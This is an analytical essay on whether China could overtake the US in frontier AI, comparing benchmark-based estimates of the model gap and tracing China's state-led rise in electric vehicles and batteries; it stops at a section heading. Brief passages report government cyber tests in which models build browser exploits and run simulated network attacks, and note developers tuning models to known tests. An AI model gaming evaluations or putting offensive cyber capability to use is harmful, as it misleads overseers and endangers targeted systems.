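# Could China overtake the US in frontier AI? What a state-led catch-up like the one in electric vehicles would require

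## What would it mean for China to overtake the US in AI?

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese companies follow. Chinese companies also once trailed in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles (EVs), but they came to lead the world in all three with heavy state support. State support here means subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit, state equity, procurement and protective rules.

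China's leaders want to repeat in AI the industrial policy that worked for EVs, batteries and solar power, according to *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, a March 2026 article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has and how strong they are. Under this approach, as the article describes it, the state pushes deployment at scale until domestic firms dominate the market. The article came out the week after China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan.

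ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* makes a similar argument about funding. Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years. ChinaTalk attributes this to state money arriving faster than the industry could absorb it, under a financing strategy that Beijing had already used in solar and EVs, though some observers see a bubble about to burst. Yang and Zhang point out that the leading firms in EVs, batteries, solar and AI are mostly private, so state funding doesn't mean that the state runs the companies.

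The Strategist's claim is also narrower than its headline suggests. The article accepts that the US still leads in frontier research and the most advanced models, and describes a Chinese bet on deployment. Whether China could overtake the US therefore depends largely on whether the comparison is about frontier AI or deployment.

### Overtaking at what?

China could overtake the US by having the most capable models, or by having the most widely used AI, at home or in third countries. It could also gain more economic output or military strength from AI than the US does, whoever built the models.

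Overtaking the US would mainly mean that Chinese developers build models that are better, across most kinds of work, than any that American developers have. Narrowing the gap or topping one test for a month wouldn't be enough. Any claim of a lead should specify which capabilities it covers, how large it is, and how long it lasts, questions the commentator Stefan Bauschard raises in *The Race to What?* (2026). Rankings of public models can miss the actual leader because developers don't release everything they have. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

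The EV comparison is hardest to apply to capability, because it is not obvious that state support can move a country past the technical frontier. It is much easier to see how state support could help Chinese AI companies sell a good-enough product cheaply and in huge volume, which is close to what Chinese carmakers did.

Capability also affects how widely a country uses AI and how much it gains from it, though how strongly is disputed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, separates four fronts: intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (staying politically stable through the economic transition). It ranks intelligence first, because better models drive both adoption and the largest geopolitical effects. Anthropic has an interest in that ranking, since it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter chip restrictions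 on them. But it also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster, and by selling cheap AI abroad.

Something similar happened with 5G mobile networks. The US rolled out 5G widely, but national security officials were left relying on hardware made in other countries, as R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, recalled in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026).

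Measuring who leads in use turns out to be awkward too. In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary compare three surveys that give three different answers:

- In a July 2024 survey by SAS and Coleman Parkes, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65% of American ones.
- McKinsey's March 2025 survey had the two regions level, at 56% for Greater China and 57% for North America.
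- Microsoft's November 2025 estimate was that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the US. In headcount that still comes to about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones.

The surveys are old for this field and count different things, so I put more weight on narrower measures, where China's position is clearer. China had about two million factory robots in 2024, more than five times as many as the US. Robots are one of the main ways AI could raise manufacturing output, and China doesn't need the best language model to use them for that.

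### What goes into a frontier model

Developers train a frontier model in two stages, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, outlines in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). First, in pretraining, the model picks up the patterns in an enormous body of text by learning to predict it. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a useful assistant. Running the trained model for customers, called inference, also takes a great many chips.

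Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, is the input that gets the most attention. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that an international panel of scientists attributed recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Algorithms here are the training methods and model design, which determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The inputs depend on each other, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and they increasingly use existing models to help build the next ones.

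Talent, electricity, data and revenue also matter, and the two countries have different strengths. Anthropic describes the researchers at Chinese labs as world-class. Edelman would still bet on the US for innovation, largely because it attracts researchers from around the world, though he warns that it could squander this advantage. China is well ahead on electricity. In 2023 it generated nearly a third of the world's supply, more than twice as much as the US. Its position on data is mixed, since it has 1.1 billion internet users but much of the text on the internet is in English. American developers have far more sales revenue and outside investment, which pay for the next round of chips.

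Behind the compute is a long supply chain, which no country controls from end to end.

| Step | What happens | Leading countries or firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minerals | Refining of gallium, germanium, graphite and rare earths | China |
| Chipmaking machines | EUV lithography, the extreme-ultraviolet light process that prints the finest chip patterns | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller |
| Chip design | Design of AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations AI models need | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (US); Huawei is the main Chinese contender |
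| Chip manufacture | Printing the designs onto silicon | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that keeps an accelerator supplied with data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Data centres | Linking thousands of accelerators and powering them | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) |
| Models | Training and inference | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (US) |

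This gives each government something to withhold. Export controls require a government licence to sell, or give access to, listed technology abroad. The US has applied broad controls to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China since October 2022. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to extend these controls to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce announced controls on any product containing as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that month in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that the US can cut off China's access to current chips and that China can make future chips much harder to build.

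Beijing has responded to the American controls by trying to reproduce nearly the whole chain at home. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said he didn't think any single country had ever done this.

### Who makes them

The main American developers are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Chinese developers include large technology companies, notably Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao), and the younger firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model performed close to American rivals with apparently a small fraction of the compute, and US politicians began talking about a "Sputnik moment".

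Most of the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them using their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe, though developers of open-weight models usually don't publish the training data, so outsiders can use and modify most of these models but can't remake them from scratch. Giving models away has helped adoption. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on platforms like Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. The practice may not last, since by May 2026 Anthropic saw Chinese labs starting to keep their best models to themselves.

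American developers also complain about distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported Chinese labs doing this to their models on a large scale, and Anthropic says the labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Chan thinks distillation probably explains only part of Chinese progress, since the labs also publish technical reports containing real innovations. Distillation requires a more capable model to copy from, so a country that had moved ahead could no longer rely on it.

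### Is it a race?

Officials in Washington mostly talk as though AI were a contest with a single winner. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) collects several such remarks, including President Trump's comment to reporters in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Senator Chris Coons cited more specific concerns about Chinese weapons, cyberattacks on American industry, and long-term economic security.

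The cyber argument is the most concrete of these. Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Chan, who dislikes the race framing, also thinks this would have been bad for the US. Even a short lead matters here, because defenders need time to repair their systems.

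According to The Strategist, Chinese leaders treat technological leadership as a core part of "comprehensive national power", the sum of a state's economic, military, technological and political strength. They also want AI to stay "controllable", which in practice means subjecting it to content controls and party oversight.

Critics of the word "race" mostly accept that the two countries are rivals, but object that they want different things. Many American developers are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any cognitive task a human can. Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that officials there take AI very seriously, but mainly as something to use in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports this with evidence from Chinese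 policy documents. The AI+ Initiative, China's main policy for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Five-Year Plan has only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI.

Americans also disagree on what winning would be. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined it as the world running on American technology rather than China's. That goal is about use, so having better models than China would be neither necessary nor sufficient for the US to win.

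Critics also argue that talking about a race helps to create one. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder compare how American officials, Chinese state media and online commenters in both countries discussed DeepSeek. American officials took the Nvidia chips behind DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that export controls were leaking and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took them as evidence that the controls had failed. Liu and Widder argue that people use such claims to justify new spending and restrictions, which are then cited as proof of the race. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná describes a similar loop, in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. Beijing Review is a state magazine and the Chinese government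 would like fewer restrictions, but the loop he describes is plausible, and Chan and Edelman say much the same about chips.

The US and China can still reach agreements on AI despite their rivalry. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, and that American labs still needed to keep their lead.

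I think the critics are right that the two governments have been aiming at different things, but this doesn't settle who will have the best models. Companies have their own aims, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. The difference in government aims does affect how much the Chinese state would support these companies. A serious state-led push for the frontier would probably involve concentrating the country's scarce advanced chips in a few organizations, and Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to do so.

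## How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, but other estimates range from six weeks to almost a year. The gap narrowed until July and had widened again by December.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Analysts convert a difference in benchmark scores into time by comparing release dates. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. If a Chinese model released in July matches an American model released in February, that gap is five months. The forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast, is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

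When the leader speeds up, the time since it was at the follower's level can be much shorter than the time the follower needs to get to where the leader is now. Suppose the leader has gained 18 points in the last three months. A follower 18 points back is three months behind. But if the follower gains 3 points a month, it needs six months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

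Measuring even the backward-looking gap involves choices, because models come out weeks or months apart and rarely have identical scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compares several measurements for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. On a broad index of capability, K3 scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). The gap is 5.3 months counting from the first and 4.4 months counting from the second. Fitting a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines gives 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on when particular models happen to be released, but they are slow to reflect a real break in the trend.

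### CAISI's eight months

The most detailed official measurement comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combines the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. In the one-parameter version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

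p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels δ, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales its scores so that each 200 points multiplies the odds by three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200. GPT-5.5 therefore had 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times the odds of solving any given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 16.

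The difference in success rates depends on how hard the task is. Where DeepSeek succeeds half the time, the model predicts that GPT-5.5 succeeds 93% of the time. Where DeepSeek succeeds 10% of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 58%. But where DeepSeek succeeds 90% of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 99%, only 9 points higher, so easy benchmarks hide most of the gap between them.

CAISI put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own technical report implied a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

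Some of CAISI's individual scores help explain the discrepancy:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in public code | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
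| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench are held-out tests. Their tasks aren't public, so developers should have had little or no chance to train on them. DeepSeek trailed by more than 30 points on both, but by no more than 7 on the science and mathematics tests and SWE-Bench Verified. Training on public test material could produce this pattern, but so could saturation, since two models that both score above 90% can't be far apart.

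CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly. There are still several reasons to be careful with the eight months:

- CAISI gives each of the five areas equal weight, so cyber and abstract reasoning make up 40% of the result with one benchmark each. DeepSeek did badly on both. A different weighting could give a shorter lag.
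- CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.
- The one-parameter formula gives each model a single ability for everything. DeepSeek tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and was far behind at hacking, which one number can't capture.
- Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private.

CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips, so it has a stake in the results. These problems don't make DeepSeek's two-month figure more believable, because DeepSeek chose its own tests.

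### Other estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a related method to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method has two parameters for each benchmark, its difficulty and how sharply scores rise with ability, so a benchmark that separates strong models well counts for more. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

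Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2026. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between Chinese and US models because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The scores behind the four-month and eight-month estimates are fairly consistent. On Epoch's scale, two of the leading Chinese models of April 2026, Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, scored 152 and 150. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, and the top American score then barely rose until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind GPT-5 but five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, and the top of that range equals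 Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same week.

Stanford University's AI Index found the two countries much closer to parity, using a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 2.7% in March 2026. By this measure the gap had grown since February 2025, when OpenAI's o1 led DeepSeek-R1 by 0.4%. The percentages don't mean much, though, because scales of this kind have no natural zero. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and on the usual Elo formula voters would prefer it about 56% of the time. Most people's everyday questions are also too easy to show which of two strong models is better at hard work.

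The estimated gap for Kimi K3 depended most on the choice of index. scaling01 found a backward-looking gap of about 1.5 months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and about five months on the ECI. The ECI figure is more informative because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is, but it was preliminary and relied partly on Moonshot's own results.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted April model. If Moonshot and Zhipu kept improving at their recent rates, they would match it 8.6 and 8.8 months after its release, respectively. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. Mythos's score was also an estimate, converted from a version of the index that Anthropic calculates itself.

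### The cyber tests

Governments have tested Chinese models most closely on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI thinks its setup slightly underrates open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

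That is a short gap, but the best American models had just made a large jump. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with them directly. In one test, each model tried to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% but well below the leading American models. The most valuable result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 never achieved it, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

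The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so even a complete attack is weak evidence that a model could breach a well-protected target.

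UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the browser test. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Why the estimates disagree

Moonshot's K3 was close to the frontier at coding but well short of it elsewhere. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and of the 35 that Moonshot reported for K3, scaling01 found that 24 tested vision or agentic work (carrying out multi-step tasks with tools) and none tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But when Epoch ran K3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, it scored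 below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Old benchmarks can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so it is a mistake to use one set for all of them. Once the leading models approach full marks, the followers appear to catch up even if the leaders are still improving at things the benchmark doesn't cover.

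Developers can also tune a model to a known test without cheating outright, for example by training it on many similar tasks. American developers have the same incentive, so this distorts the gap only if Chinese developers do more of it or benefit more from it. CAISI's results on held-out benchmarks are consistent with either possibility, though two benchmarks are a small sample. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave private tests more weight in its index "to prevent gaming".

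American companies also have models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its partners did and well before the public had anything comparable. This delay hardly affects the backward-looking gap, because K3 was far below Mythos's level and analysts matched K3 to older, public models. The delay matters a great deal for the forward-looking gap, since the unreleased model is the one Chinese developers have to match. They may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American developers do more safety testing before release, which could add about a month to the real lead.

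### Narrowing until July, wider by December

Nearly every tracker showed China gaining on the US in the first half of 2026. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. Distillation from American models probably contributed to these gains. The Chinese model K3, released in July, briefly ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index.

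The next two months went badly for Chinese developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. The Chinese press article *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming 佘宗明, 2026) noted that Chinese companies had released only small, cheap models since late July. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model on the index reached 12 points. Yet on 9 October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at a record low of around 3%.

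Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the 12-point gap to 3 on 24 October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it also passed GPT-6 Astra. After Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its test set three days later, the same model was 11 points behind Astra and 12 behind the leader.

| Date in 2026 | Test set | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
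| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October | Old | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | New | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Early December | New | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The December scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi Ruifeng 祁瑞峰, 2026). Kimi had dropped to 12th, and no Chinese model was in the top ten.

Nine of the 15 points by which the gap grew between October and December therefore came from changing the tests, since no model got better or worse in those three days. The other six points reflect a real widening, because American developers released better models while the test set stayed essentially the same. Six points in six weeks is still a lot, but new releases tend to move the gap in jumps, and the next Chinese flagship could reverse some of the increase.

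The nine points suggest that the old index understated the gap, though they can't show that China fell behind in October. Private or held-out tests make up 60% of the new index, and Chinese models may do worse on these than on public tests. In coding, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, 67%, on the public test Terminal-Bench 4.0. On FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

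Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was widest on two tests that Artificial Analysis doesn't count as private. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which gives models scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Kimi seems to have been weaker at difficult scientific work all along, and the old index gave such work less weight.

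Measured in months, the December gap looks smaller than 18 points might suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a separate Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress over time, and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Both results can be right, because American models improved so quickly in the autumn that a level only three months old was already far below the best. When the leading models are improving that fast, the number of days a model is behind is a poor guide to how long it will take to catch up.

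### What the trend lines predict

Extrapolating these gaps has a poor record so far. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin himself doubted the line. When he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed at just under five months for the whole period.

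scaling01 ran into the same problem in July. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models were on course to pass American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI the lines never crossed. The ECI is the better guide here, because the old Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese developers had improved fastest.

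But the ECI forecast depends heavily on Anthropic, which was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview. Zhipu was gaining 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. Zhipu was therefore slowly closing in on OpenAI, while Anthropic was pulling away from the others.

Anthropic may also be speeding up. According to Qi, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025, probably because the company uses AI heavily in its own research. The estimate is quite uncertain. Ahmed (2026) warned the same month in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

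## How did China come to lead in solar, batteries and electric cars?

China's lead in electric cars took about 20 years to build, and the first 12 produced little. The state began funding research in 2001, yet only 18,000 electric vehicles were sold in China in 2013. Several of the policies that eventually worked were revised versions of ones that had failed.

Factories in China made about 16 million of the world's nearly 22 million electric cars in 2025, according to *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that counts plug-in hybrids as electric. They also made over 80% of the battery cells and more than 90% of the anode material in them. Chinese-owned carmakers made 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026). Their share is smaller than that of factories in China partly because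 Tesla and other foreign companies also build cars there.

Two Chinese companies supply more than half of the world's electric car batteries. From January to October 2026, CATL had 38.4% of the market and BYD, which also makes cars, had 15.6%, according to figures from the Korean firm SNE Research reported in Sina Auto's *全球EV电池市场* (2026). The seven Chinese companies in the top ten together had 73.6%, while South Korea's three big makers had 12%. China also makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.

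### A way round the petrol engine

Chinese officials first backed electric vehicles mainly to save oil. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) traces the idea to worries about oil imports, which grew with Chinese manufacturing in the late 1990s. The second reason was that Chinese carmakers still couldn't make a world-class petrol engine, despite decades of joint ventures with foreign companies. Electric cars don't need one, and few foreign companies were making them.

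In 2001 the science ministry added electric vehicles to the 863 Programme, a state research scheme named after its founding date, March 1986. *Driving a Green Future* (Jin, He and colleagues, 2021) puts the funding for 2001 to 2005 at just ¥880 million ($135 million), split between hybrids, fuel cells and battery-electric vehicles. Partnerships of carmakers and universities used the money to build prototypes. In 2007 a new rule allowed manufacturers to mass-produce such vehicles, and about 500 Chinese-made ones ran at the Beijing Olympics the next year. At that point few Chinese companies understood the important technologies well, and the industry had no proper supply chain.

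They did have a base of parts makers, which foreign carmakers had helped build. The foreign carmakers had brought their main suppliers to China, and these suppliers gradually bought more of their own parts from Chinese firms. But the chance to sell directly to a carmaker came mostly from Chinese brands, which bought 60.8% of their parts from Chinese suppliers in 2006, compared with 15.4% for foreign carmakers in China.

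### Finding the first buyers

By 2009 Chinese companies could build electric vehicles but had almost nobody to sell them to. A programme called Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles made city governments the first customers. The plan was for ten cities to each add 1,000 vehicles a year for three years, starting with buses, taxis and other public fleets. The central government paid up to ¥500,000 (about $76,000) towards each battery-electric bus. Cities had to add their own subsidies and build chargers.

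The programme grew to 25 cities but fell far short of its targets. By the end of 2012 these cities had put about 23,000 vehicles into public fleets, compared with the roughly 53,000 that local targets implied. Private sales fell even further short: five cities had promised 129,000 private electric cars within three years, but buyers bought about 4,000. Jin and colleagues found that only seven of the 25 cities had reached 1,000 vehicles, while Schindowski and colleagues write that no city met its target.

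The failure had fairly ordinary causes. There were few models to choose from, the early ones weren't ready for daily service, and chargers were scarce. Some cities also restricted public fleets and car buyers to locally made vehicles, which fragmented an already tiny market.

The ministries kept the programme and extended it to 88 cities and then, in 2015, to the whole country. They also pressed local governments to stop shutting out vehicles from elsewhere, and continued the purchase subsidies to offset the high price of electric cars. The government paid the manufacturer, which took that amount off the price.

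Beijing's city government found a much cheaper way to attract private buyers. Since 2011 it had limited new car registrations by lottery to reduce congestion. After severe smog in 2013, it cut the annual limit from 240,000 to 150,000 and set aside 20,000 of these for new energy vehicles, the official category for battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel cell vehicles. By 2017 it was setting aside 60,000, or two in every five new plates. On the worst smog days, it allowed petrol cars on the roads only every other day but exempted electric cars. Some other cities auctioned plates for petrol cars, occasionally for as much as the car itself cost, and exempted electric cars.

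The city of Beijing wanted less smog and traffic, drivers wanted license plates, and carmakers gained private customers. The city had a few thousand electric vehicles at the end of 2013 and 60,000 by 2017, two-thirds of them private cars. Nationwide, sales passed 330,000 in 2015, up from 18,000 two years earlier, and China overtook every other country as a market for electric vehicles.

### Fraud, chargers and the battery list

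Some of those 330,000 vehicles were fake. In 2016 investigators caught at least five manufacturers, mostly bus makers, collecting subsidies illegally. Companies had claimed subsidies for unfinished vehicles, forged sales receipts and moved the same battery from one vehicle body to another. Others sold vehicles to their own affiliates, which never drove them.

Because the subsidy paid for volume, companies had inflated the number of vehicles they reported. In late 2016 the ministries linked payments to range and energy efficiency, which are harder to improve without better technology. Commercial vehicles now had to drive 30,000 kilometres before their makers could collect the subsidy. The ministries also planned to phase out the subsidy after 2020.

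Chargers needed separate government support, because drivers wouldn't buy electric cars without them and companies had little reason to build them before there were more electric cars. In October 2015 the government decided to build chargers "moderately ahead of demand", with a target of 12,000 more large charging and battery-swap stations by 2020. This was probably a good use of money. *The Role of Government in the Market for Electric Vehicles*, which covers 150 Chinese cities, found that investment in charging was much more cost-effective than purchase subsidies.

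Chinese battery makers faced strong competition from South Korea's LG Chem and Samsung SDI, which had plants in China. In 2015 the industry ministry began publishing a list of battery makers that met its technical standards. By 2016 the list included 57 companies, none of them foreign, according to Quartz. Applying was officially voluntary, but carmakers were more likely to qualify for subsidies if they used batteries from a listed company. Caixin's *Electric-Vehicle Makers Hit By Battery Troubles* (2016) reported that carmakers faced uncertainty after the ministry left out both Korean companies.

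The policy was stricter in practice than on paper. In 2019 the ministry gave preliminary approval to five models with Korean batteries, then refused them subsidies. Argus Media's *China keeps EV sector shut for Korean battery producers* notes that subsidies could be worth as much as 40% of a car's price, so carmakers that chose Korean batteries were at a large disadvantage. Reuters' *China scraps list of recommended auto battery suppliers* (2019) reported that the ministry scrapped the list that June. By then, Chinese firms had had four years to grow under its protection.

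### Making carmakers sell electric cars

Subsidies were expensive, so the government looked for a way to keep electric car production growing without them. Its dual-credit system, announced in 2017, applied to any company that made or imported more than 30,000 conventional cars a year. For every 100 conventional cars it made or imported, a company had to earn 10 new energy credits in 2019 and 12 in 2020. One electric car could earn several credits, so a company with a million conventional cars in 2019 needed roughly 50,000 electric cars to earn its 100,000 credits.

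Companies with too few credits could buy them from those with a surplus. This shifted some of the cost from the government to companies that mostly made petrol cars, and gave electric car specialists another source of income. Rhodium Group's *Worlds Apart* estimates that surplus credits brought in billions for companies such as BYD and Tesla.

By 2018 China had plenty of electric vehicles, but many were buses or very small cars for car-sharing fleets. That July the Shanghai government signed an agreement with Tesla for a large factory, and helped with cheap land, lower taxes and favourable loans. Officials hoped Tesla's brand would make electric cars in general more desirable, as the iPhone had done for smartphones. They also wanted a strong rival to push Chinese carmakers to improve. People in China call this the "catfish effect", from the idea that a predator in the tank keeps the other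 fish moving.

Tesla had to buy parts locally, and its suppliers could also sell to Chinese carmakers. The government kept foreign companies out of the battery market while helping Tesla, a foreign carmaker, expand. Both policies helped domestic firms, which needed protection in batteries and stronger competition in cars.

### Five hundred companies and a price war

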